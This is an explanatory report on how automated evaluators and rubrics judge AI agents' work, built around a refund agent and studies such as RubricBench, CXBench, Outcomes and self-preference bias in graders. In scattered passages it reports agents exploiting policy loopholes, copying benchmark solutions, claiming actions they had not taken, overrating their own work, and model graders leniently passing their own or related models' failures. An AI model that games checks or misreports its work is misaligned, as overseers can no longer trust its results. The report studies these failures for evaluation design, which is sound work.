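If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, or 36%. When *τ-bench* introduced the measure in 2024, agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on its retail tasks. Models have improved much since then, but a single success rate still doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task.

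### Who sets the threshold?

No agent will meet the criteria every time, so the retailer needs a threshold for how much error it will tolerate. A single pass rate is a poor threshold because errors differ in cost. Suppose a wrong payment costs the retailer $80 and a wrong refusal costs $200, including the complaint and lost business. Two agents each handle 970 of the day's 1,000 requests correctly. One makes 25 wrong payments and five wrong refusals, which cost $3,000. The other makes five wrong payments and 25 wrong refusals, which cost $5,400.

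The same costs bear on doubtful claims. If $v$ is the probability that a claim is valid, paying is cheaper on average than refusing when

$$v > \frac{C_{\text{pay}}}{C_{\text{pay}} + C_{\text{refuse}}} = \frac{80}{80+200} \approx 0.29$$

where $C_{\text{pay}}$ is the cost of a wrong payment and $C_{\text{refuse}}$ that of a wrong refusal. On these figures, the retailer should pay some claims that are more likely to be invalid than valid. A manager might reasonably balk at this, since word would get round and false claims would increase. The sum is only as good as the two costs, and no log or benchmark contains the price of an annoyed customer.

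A manager who is responsible for both kinds of loss should therefore set the threshold, rather than finance or customer service alone. Engineers can report the agent's error rates and what it would cost to lower them.

Different criteria also deserve different thresholds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a practitioner's complaint that the researchers' tool set one global limit on how often its checks could wrongly fail good work. The practitioner said that some criteria can fail now and then, while for others "this must absolutely pass". The retailer might tolerate a clumsy reply in one case out of 20, but it would hardly tolerate a change to a stranger's account.

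A small set of cases can't confirm a strict threshold. An agent that gets 6% of requests wrong has about a 1 in 22 chance of passing all 50 cases in a test set, and would then mishandle 60 of its 1,000 daily requests. Anthropic defends small sets for early development, when each change to the agent has a large effect, but says more mature agents may need larger ones.

### Who writes the criteria?

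Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own evaluations. The most effective was to have a dedicated team own the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams contributed most of the tasks and ran the evaluations. A central team can keep the test systems working and notice when two departments use "resolved" in different senses, but it won't know details of the daily work, such as that customers often return coats with the tags tucked inside the sleeve.

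Writing careful criteria is slow, and the main resource it requires is expert time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, defining what they would accept into the projects they maintain. Cognition sells coding agents and is describing its own product. Refund criteria should take far less time, since one set covers thousands of similar requests.

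A language model can help write the criteria. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests giving the model an example of known good work, asking it to analyse what makes the work good, and turning the analysis into a rubric. Anthropic says this often gives better results than writing criteria without an example. EvalGen, the tool in Shankar and colleagues' study, used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, and eight of the nine practitioners who tried it were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. One said that it cured "writer's block".

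People can like a list of criteria that misses something important. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much model-written rubrics miss. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same instruction, and chose pairs that were difficult to judge, such as the many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts who had not seen the responses wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for each instruction. Model evaluators then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric.

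| Model evaluator | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

On a task where guessing would be right half the time, every model did better with a rubric it had written itself. But the two stronger models gained only about three percentage points this way, and the experts' rubric added more than 20 on top of that. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'.

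The model's rubrics tended to omit requirements to ask for missing information or to refuse a request. In one case, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. The effect was largest on safety tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 25–29% with self-written rubrics and about 90% with the experts' rubrics, which specified when to refuse. A refund rubric drafted by a model could similarly reward the agent for guessing which order a customer means.

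The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A criterion that matches none of the experts' may still be sensible, and newer models may draft better ones. The models in the study also had only a bare instruction, whereas the retailer could supply its policy and past cases, which would probably help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples wrote poor rubrics, and that the rubrics came closer to human ones when the model first retrieved similar examples. This supports Anthropic's advice to begin from good work. But a perfectly handled jacket refund doesn't show when to refuse, so the retailer should also supply a good refusal and a good referral to staff. A model can then write the first draft, while the clerks look for what is missing and someone with authority approves the result.

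### Can anyone fix the criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't know their acceptance criteria until they have judged some of the work, although the criteria are supposed to exist before anyone judges it. The nine practitioners in their study were evaluating a model that picked out names and other entities from tweets. They could write criteria first or grade some outputs first, and in either case their criteria kept changing as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift.

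Participants added some criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant who had started by writing criteria said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples first. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most were.

The study can't show whether those two had learned what they wanted or had lowered their standard to fit the model. The difference matters a lot to an organisation. If a refund clerk reads 30 refusals and realises that customers need to know which rule applied, the criteria have improved. If the clerk sees that the agent often takes three days and decides that three days is quick enough, the agent's performance has in effect set the deadline.

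Later work has found similar changes in other settings. In the ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's outputs with a model evaluator's scores, disagreed with some of them, and responded by clarifying the wording, refining the scales and adding context. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs, and notes that the resulting rules must account for every input, including kinds the person hasn't looked at yet. Even settled criteria can go out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed model evaluator comes to agree less with the human policy it is meant to apply, which can happen just because new kinds of case arrive. For example, the refund evaluator might work well all year and then make mistakes in January, when people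 return presents they didn't buy.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare this to courts, which keep facing cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Their evidence comes from nine people and one fairly open-ended task, so it doesn't show that every criterion drifts. Criteria for tone, helpfulness or what counts as "unused" are more likely to change than "the refund does not exceed the price paid", which will probably stay the same however many refunds are checked.

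The practical answer is to version the criteria. The clerks grade a first batch of cases, revise the criteria as they go, and then freeze them as version 1. The evaluator applies version 1 to new work until someone issues version 2, with a date and a reason. The evaluator therefore judges each new refund by criteria that were set beforehand, though no version has to be final. Anthropic's platform partly supports this by letting developers upload a rubric as a file and reuse it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting model evaluators, recommends recording the concept an evaluation is meant to measure, the criteria used as a proxy for it, and how the team validated any new criteria. Such a record would also make it easier to notice when someone had relaxed a standard because the agent kept failing it.

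When the retailer revises a criterion, scores under version 2 aren't comparable with scores under version 1 unless it judges a set of old cases again under both. A software team can rerun its tests after a change, but the retailer also has to decide what it owes customers whom it refused under version 1 and would pay under version 2. Those customers may have to wait until someone remembers their cases.

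### What bad criteria do to a verdict

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. It later scored 95%. Most of the gain came from replacing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that this change raised the score to 78%. Repairs to the evaluation accounted for the remaining 17 points.

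The maintainers had reproduced each paper's results three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range left no room for rounding. Anthropic's guide mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the evaluator expected 96.124991…. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the evaluator rejected answers based on valid readings. The maintainers accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. Few of these faults had been visible when the best agents scored around 20%, because weak agents rarely got far enough to reach them. The retailer's criteria could likewise look sound until the agent becomes good enough to solve a case in an unexpected way.

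A single word can have the same effect. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, set some tasks that told agents to reach a stated score, but they passed only if they exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models that ignored the instruction were therefore scored better than models that followed it. The retailer would make the same mistake if its policy required approval "above $100" but its code check also required it at exactly $100.

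The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 "failed" in τ²-bench is harder to classify. A customer wanted to change the flight on a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. The policy did allow cabin changes, as well as flight changes in higher cabins, so the agent proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight. The evaluator expected a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the solution insightful and legitimate, while acknowledging that in other contexts such a path could count as gaming the rules. But Anthropic's system card for the model, a longer technical report, described such workarounds as conflicting with the policy's apparent intent.

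The customer would have got the flight at a higher price, which was better for them than a refusal. The evaluator's mistake was to assume an answer that the policy had not settled. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the airline meant to prevent every route to a change, the workarounds stopped. Anthropic also corrected faults in the airline tasks, including some unrelated to loopholes. The faulty criteria had made two models look equal, with Opus 4.5 at 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at 70%. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

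Cao's audit suggests that the booking was one of several such cases. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on clauses with more than one defensible reading. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at those tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others, while two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven tasks. In one task, all 12 attempts failed because the agents applied a stricter reading of a compensation clause than the one used in the answer key. The sample is small, and Cao judged which readings were defensible, but the benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, contains independent revisions of all seven tasks. These revisions changed individual instructions and answers, and they permit the upgrade in one task but forbid it in another under the same clause. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy instead, which would settle future cases too.

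No retail task had this problem, although the retail policy also had two gaps. The retail tools blocked the doubtful actions, so the agents had no chance to interpret the rules differently. The refund agent's payment tool could likewise reject clearance items, but it can't do much about the requirement that items be "unused".

Even a widely used test can have many faulty criteria. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, in which models write code for real software projects and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI withdrew the advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%)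 to be broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so their count leaves out any faults the filter missed. A separate audit, which one developer described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, but a broken task can still be solvable.

Some of the faults cause good work to fail, because the tests require details that the instructions never mentioned or the instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Others let bad work pass, because the tests cover too little of what the task requested. The engineers found inadequate coverage in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents found it in 4.1%, which is a reason not to leave the review of criteria to models alone.

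The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in this benchmark. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, then the faulty tasks they passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests and copying could each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

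Reviewing failed cases can reveal a bad criterion. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for τ-bench's airline tasks in which a model reads the transcript, policy and answer key of each failed run. The procedure attributes a failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably met the customer's request, and failed for a reason best explained by a fault in the task. The retailer could sort its own agent's failures this way. It would also have to read some of the passed runs, because a criterion that is too lax passes runs that should fail.

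## How does an automated evaluator accept or return work?

Once the retailer has settled its criteria, an automated evaluator can apply them to the 1,000 requests a day. It can accept a piece of work, return it to the agent with reasons, or send it to a person. Returning work only helps while the agent can still change it. For example, the agent can rewrite an unsent reply, but it can't recall $80 that has reached a customer's bank account.

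### Code checks, models and people

A code check works on whatever a system has recorded in a fixed form. For the $80 jacket, it can use the payment provider's records to confirm that the money went to the right customer, compare the delivery and posting dates, and run again the next day in case the provider has reversed the payment. It always gives the same result on the same records, but it can reject correct work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic's guide to evaluations mentions that in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. The retailer's criterion, "one refund of the price paid", has a similar fault. A customer who paid $30 with a gift card and $50 with a bank card should get two refunds, which the check would reject.

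A model evaluator can judge whether the reply to the customer is clear, which a database query can't. Its other judgements depend on what its designer lets it see. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated business systems, a score based only on the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four of the systems tested, compared with a score that also covered the agents' actions and the resulting records. In all 16 runs of the benchmark, the most common kind of failure was a wrong action.

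Anthropic recommends using a separate model evaluator for each aspect of the work, and letting each one answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. An evaluator that has only the reply should answer "Unknown" when asked whether the customer got the money. The retailer must then decide how to handle these cases, and the obvious choice is to send them to staff.

A person can gather the most evidence. A clerk, for example, can fetch the jacket from the warehouse or phone the customer, and can also notice that the criterion itself is wrong.

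| Evaluator | What it can see of the refund | Cost per case | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Payments, dates, approvals | Almost nothing once someone has written it | Rejects valid variations; ignores anything it doesn't test |
| Model evaluator | Any text it receives, plus records if it has tools | A charge for using the model | Verdicts vary between runs; may guess |
| Refund clerk | All of this, and the jacket | A few minutes of staff time | Tires, disagrees with colleagues, can't keep up |

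Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly, and the retailer's criteria already divide the work this way. Running the code first saves money, because there's little point in paying a model to assess the tone of a reply about a refund if the code finds that the refund was never issued.

### Combining the verdicts

Each refund gets several verdicts, and the retailer needs a rule for turning them into one. With a weighted score, the evaluator accepts the work if

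$$\sum_i w_i s_i \ge T$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $T$ is the threshold. Suppose the retailer gives payment a weight of 40%, clarity 30%, politeness 20% and speed 10%, and accepts anything that scores at least 60%. An agent that pays nothing but writes a quick, clear and polite reply scores exactly 60% and passes.

Requiring every check to pass prevents this, but it also adds up the evaluators' mistakes. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of good cases, and the mistakes are independent, the share of good cases that fail at least one check is

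$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\%$$

If the agent handled all 1,000 of a day's requests correctly, the evaluator would still return about 114 of them. Adding checks doesn't necessarily catch more bad work, because five good checks on the payment won't catch a bad reply that a weak check misses.

The retailer can return fewer good cases by requiring a pass only on payments and other customers' records and by using a weighted score for the reply's tone and clarity.

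### Should the evaluator check the steps?

An evaluator that checks only the outcome leaves the agent free to find its own route, which Anthropic generally prefers. But some steps are part of what the organisation owes its customers. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction. Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank that requires written confirmation of the complaint must tell the customer so and give an address. Two agents could file identical disputes, and a check of the final record would pass both, even if only one had given this notice.

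CXBench therefore gives separate verdicts on outcome and process. Code checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A model evaluator reads the conversation for requirements such as not making misleading promises. Both have to pass. Across seven models, 69.3% of the 840 runs reached the correct outcome, but only 13.8% also passed the process check. Four out of five runs with the correct outcome therefore broke at least one of the encoded requirements.

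That figure partly reflects a strict rule for combining verdicts, under which a run fails if the model evaluator finds even one minor failure. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time would meet all ten in only about 20% of runs. Senior software engineers reviewed how the researchers turned the regulations into criteria, and Yu and colleagues state that a failed check isn't a legal finding. The result is good evidence that outcome checks miss required steps, but weaker evidence about how often agents break the law.

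Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a similar gap in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Depending on the model and domain, 27–78% of the benchmark's reported successes involved some violation. An agent committed a violation if it missed a step, misstated the policy, invented a detail such as a price, or claimed an action it hadn't taken. By the benchmark's own check, the best agent completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts. When violations counted as failures, no agent completed more than 24%. However, the evaluator, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents tested.

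The retailer can decide which steps to check by asking whether it would mind if the agent skipped one and still reached the same result. It would mind, for example, if the agent paid a $150 refund before staff approved it, even if they would have approved it anyway.

Software can also enforce a step so that nobody has to judge it afterwards. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only draft an action, and the surrounding software carries it out once the customer has confirmed the details. A refund agent could likewise propose a payment that the retailer's system makes only after the checks have passed. The evaluator could then return a bad proposal to the agent before the retailer paid any money.

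### A loop that returns work

Anthropic sells a ready-made version of such an arrangement for written work. Outcomes is a feature of Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The name is slightly confusing, because the evaluator usually judges a file the agent has produced, such as a report or spreadsheet, instead of the state of a company's records. Anthropic's documentation and a worked example by its staff, Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe the procedure:

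1. A person supplies a description of the task, which the agent reads, and a rubric, which the evaluator reads.
2. The agent produces a draft.
3. The platform starts an evaluator with its own context window, the body of text that a model can take into account at once. The evaluator sees the rubric and the draft, but not the agent's reasoning.
4. The evaluator judges each criterion and explains what failed.
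5. If anything failed, the explanation goes back to the agent, which revises the draft. A fresh evaluator then judges the whole draft again.

The loop runs for up to three iterations by default, and a developer can raise the limit to 20. Each evaluation ends in one of five results:

| Result | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | The work met the rubric | The session becomes idle |
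| needs_revision | Something failed | The agent tries again |
| max_iterations_reached | The limit came before a pass | The agent sends a last message, then the session becomes idle |
| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The session becomes idle |
| interrupted | Someone stopped the work | The developer can set a new task |

The session becomes idle whether the run succeeds, fails or uses up its attempts. The deployer's software therefore has to read the result as well as wait for the agent to stop. Otherwise, it could publish a report that the evaluator has just rejected.

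Anthropic does not show developers the evaluator's reasoning. They see only that the evaluator is running and, when it finishes, its explanation. An explanation that all six quotations match their sources is again a model's report of its own work, and without the reasoning, the developer can't see how carefully the evaluator checked.

According to Nowicki and Bhat, the evaluator uses the same model and tools as the agent. Its separate context keeps the agent from persuading it to pass the work, but the shared model leaves a risk of self-preference bias. Sharing tools is also a problem for tasks like refunds, because if the agent had a tool for paying them, the evaluator would presumably have it too, which defeats the purpose of separating the two roles. The retailer would be safer if neither could pay refunds and a separate system released the money.

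### Three passes over a research brief

Nowicki and Bhat's example is a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. The task listed seven topics in a few words each, such as "Demand charges", fees that depend on how much power a station draws at its peak. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could cite at most six sources and had to copy a short quotation from each. The rubric specified what counted as covering each topic. It also required the evaluator to open every cited page, find the exact quotation, and decide whether it supported the claim.

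The evaluator returned the brief twice and accepted it on the third pass, after 12 minutes and 56 seconds.

| Pass | What the evaluator rejected | Wording in the rubric that caused it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Demand charges described without a number | "a $/kW figure or a % of operating cost" |
| First | A charging company's loss cited to a news site | "the citation for it must be the SEC filing itself" |
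| Second | The loss cited to a press release filed with the SEC | "10-K or 10-Q", and "not a press release" |
| Third | Nothing | |

Companies listed in the US must file annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the SEC, their regulator. On the second pass, the agent found a page on the SEC's website, but it was the company's earnings press release, attached to a different kind of filing. An evaluator with only the task's words, "Named-operator economics", would have had no reason to object to the press release, or even to the news article.

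Nowicki and Bhat warn that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". An evaluator told to check that the brief covers demand charges can skim for a paragraph on them and pass the brief without opening a source. They recommend making the evaluator produce evidence, such as the figure it found or the page it fetched. In the retailer's rubric, "the reply explains the refusal" could become "quote the sentence that names the rule, and the policy clause it refers to".

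They also advise that a rubric rule out shortcuts in advance, for example by forbidding the evaluator to accept a copy of a dead page on another site. The rubric should list what to ignore too, since an evaluator can otherwise keep returning work over style. They prefer an evaluator that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because an extra round is better than ending the loop with a bad draft. That makes sense for a research brief, though every extra round gives the agent another chance to satisfy the evaluator without fixing the problem.

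The accepted brief appears to break the rubric in two places. The rubric required the most recent 10-K or 10-Q from the company, EVgo, and the evaluator accepted one for 2024. A newer filing was almost certainly available by the time of the run on 6 May 2026, because EVgo (2026) had announced its 2025 results on 3 March, and the cover of its 2025 annual report gives its share count as of 20 February 2026. The quotation cited for the loss of $126.7 million is also just the heading of a financial table, without the figure. The evaluator had marked all seven topics as covered and all six citations as verified, and Nowicki and Bhat present the result as a full pass.

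The evaluator was strict about document type, for which the rubric specified what to accept and refuse. But the rubric required the "most recent" filing without telling the evaluator to look for a newer one, and none of the three explanations addresses whether one existed. The retailer's "within 30 days" requirement could fail in the same way unless the evaluator has to state both dates.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations on the company's internal benchmarks. These are the vendor's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or explain who judged success, an important omission because Outcomes is itself meant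 to judge success. One customer, Wisedocs, uses Outcomes to grade document reviews against its own guidelines, and Anthropic reports that the reviews now run 50% faster.

### Agents that agree on what "done" means

In Outcomes, a person writes the rubric before the agent starts. In a design that Anthropic published in March 2026, agents do part of that job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies the designer, Prithvi Rajasekaran, as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. He wanted Claude to build complete applications over several hours without human help.

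Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the agent doing the work because agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. The separate evaluator was also a language model and still tended to rate the output of language models generously, but he found that making it sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

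The design has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application. In the first version, it builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator then clicks through the application in a browser as a user would and checks the database behind it. It scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A sprint fails if any score is below the minimum for that criterion.

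Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean, in what Rajasekaran called a sprint contract. The generator wrote a file proposing what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed, and the generator wrote no code before then. Rajasekaran had kept the planner's specification general, because a wrong technical detail in it would have spread into everything built on it, so the two agents still had to turn it into testable criteria. In one project, the contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria for a single part of the application.

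This stops the generator from redefining success after seeing what it managed to build. But both parties to the contract were language models. If they had agreed on 27 criteria for the wrong feature, the evaluator would have checked all 27 and passed it. The retailer's agents could likewise agree that a refund is "done" when the payment provider accepts the request, although the manager meant that the customer has the money.

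The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, it found genuine faults, then decided they weren't important and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in less obvious places. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for cases where its judgement differed from his, and rewrote its instructions. For the earlier design experiments, he had also given it examples with detailed scores, so that its scores would match his taste. The evaluator therefore applied one engineer's standards, which worked because he was also the person who wanted the application.

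The wording of the criteria affected the work because the generator could read them too. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. Scores generally rose with more rounds of feedback, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

His main comparison used one prompt, for a program that lets people make simple video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a program with working games, although the physics were rough and one level had a wall he couldn't jump over.

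The comparison can't show how much of this came from the evaluator. The planner had also turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, so the two systems were not building the same thing. Rajasekaran describes one run of each system and judged the results himself.

When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, he removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The agents then built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still caught serious gaps, such as a recording button that did not record. It could not hear the music, so its feedback on the sound was of limited use.

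He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. Fewer tasks meet that condition as models improve, and several stronger models have been released since. An ordinary refund is probably easy enough for an agent to handle reliably without an evaluator. But the retailer would want a check on payments even if the agent almost never failed, because a failure would be expensive and a code check costs little.

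### Who may declare the work finished?

Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, has a feature called Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews it. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it, so the agent and the evaluator come from different companies. The review covers the reliability of sources, completeness, and whether evidence supports each key claim. The reviewer then writes an improved version itself, instead of returning the draft as the evaluator in Outcomes does.

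In the announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gauravanand (2026) writes that this strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". But a reviewer that produces the final text seems to be a second author. Rewriting avoids a round of back-and-forth, but the announcement mentions no further check on what the reviewer adds. Microsoft reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, than the best system in the original DRACO paper. This is again a company's result for its own product, and the evaluator, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as the model that writes the drafts.

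Coding tools show the disagreement more plainly. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature in which a user writes down the desired result, the evidence that would prove it and what must not change. The coding agent, Codex, then works until it has compared the result with that evidence, and it can mark the goal complete itself. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar command, /goal, but a separate small model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the agent has met the condition. The small model costs very little to run, but it can't open files or run tests, so it depends on what the agent has brought into the conversation. The two companies released nearly the same command within days of each other but reached different conclusions about who gets to declare the work done, a director at the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat.

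The designs leave different decisions to people:

| Design | States the requirement | Defines the criteria | Applies them | Accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A person | A person, perhaps from a model's draft | A fresh evaluator each time | The evaluator ends the loop; the deployer decides what to do with the file |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | A person, briefly; the planner expands it | An engineer sets the general ones; two agents agree on the rest | The evaluator | The person who wanted the application |
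| Critique | The user | Microsoft | The reviewing model, which also rewrites | The reader of the report |
| Codex goals | The user | The user, perhaps from the agent's draft | The agent | The agent ends the work; the user decides whether to use it |
| Claude Code's /goal | The user | The user | A small separate model | The evaluator ends the work; the user decides whether to use it |

In all five, a person can still check the finished work before using it, but nobody has to. Anthropic presents not having to review each attempt as a benefit of Outcomes. A research brief can go unread without harming anyone, but when a pass automatically triggers a refund, nobody has the chance to reject the work before the refund is issued.

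## What goes wrong when a model grades itself or a close relative?

If the retailer pays refunds as soon as an evaluator passes them, the evaluator has to catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent refunds the $80 jacket on a Thursday. The bank takes three working days, so the money will arrive on Tuesday, but the agent counts calendar days and promises it by Sunday. An evaluator that is a copy of the same model may count the days the same way and pass the message. This is a shared error, and it can happen without favouritism. The evaluator could also judge the message more leniently because it resembles what the evaluator would have written, which is self-preference bias. The two problems can look identical from outside, but their remedies partly differ.

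How likely either problem is depends on how closely the evaluator is related to the agent.

| Evaluator | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same context | Slips that a second look catches | The agent's earlier reasoning, favouritism and shared errors |
| The same model, in a fresh context | The influence of the agent's earlier reasoning | Favouritism and shared errors |
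| Another model of the same family | Some quirks of the particular model | Favouritism towards relatives; errors from similar training |
| A model from another developer | Much of the favouritism | Errors that models from different companies have in common |

Anthropic's Outcomes loop uses the second arrangement, and Microsoft's Critique uses the fourth. A fresh context helps only if it excludes the agent's account of its own work, because confident language can mislead any evaluator, whether or not it is related to the agent.

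### Passing one's own failures

A model that rates its own work highly may be biased or may simply have done good work, so researchers need an independent way of knowing whether the work is good. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check. One set came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. The other came from 5,685 tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, which were turned into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models from five families did the tasks, and each then judged all the work, one criterion at a time.

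Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that the work had failed, so that every pass was a false pass. They then calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the evaluator's own work}}{\text{average false-pass rate on work by unrelated models}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. An evaluator that is lenient with everyone also scores 1, because its leniency raises both rates. A second ratio puts the work of the evaluator's relatives on top instead of its own. These are some of the results for LiveCodeBench:

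| Evaluator | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio, own code | Ratio, relatives' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
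| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Six of the twelve evaluators were over 50% more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own. Using a related model as the grader often helped little. Claude Haiku was about as lenient with Claude Sonnet's code as with its own, and gpt-oss-120B was more lenient with GPT-5's code than with its own.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate evaluator of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own code failed only 337 tests, so wrongly passing 128 of those failures barely lowered its overall accuracy. GPT-5 does worst when checking its own work, but a retailer that chose an evaluator by overall accuracy could still pick it for that job.

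Difficulty explains much of the twenty-fold gap, but not all of it. Good programmers make subtle mistakes, so anyone would find GPT-5's bugs harder to spot than a weak model's. When Pombal and colleagues compared only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5's ratio fell to about 5.5. They also grouped the work by how often all twelve evaluators judged it correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

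The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. The highest, GPT-5's 1.47, is based on seven false passes among 32 failed criteria and could easily be due to chance.

For criteria that a program can't check, the researchers used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. They treated the majority vote of five evaluators, one from each model family, as the correct verdict. After adjusting for each evaluator's general leniency, they found that Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, raised its own score by nearly 11 points out of 100. GPT-5, a leading model, raised its own by 4.6 points, which could still change the order of a ranking. The two Llama models graded their own work more harshly than other models' work.

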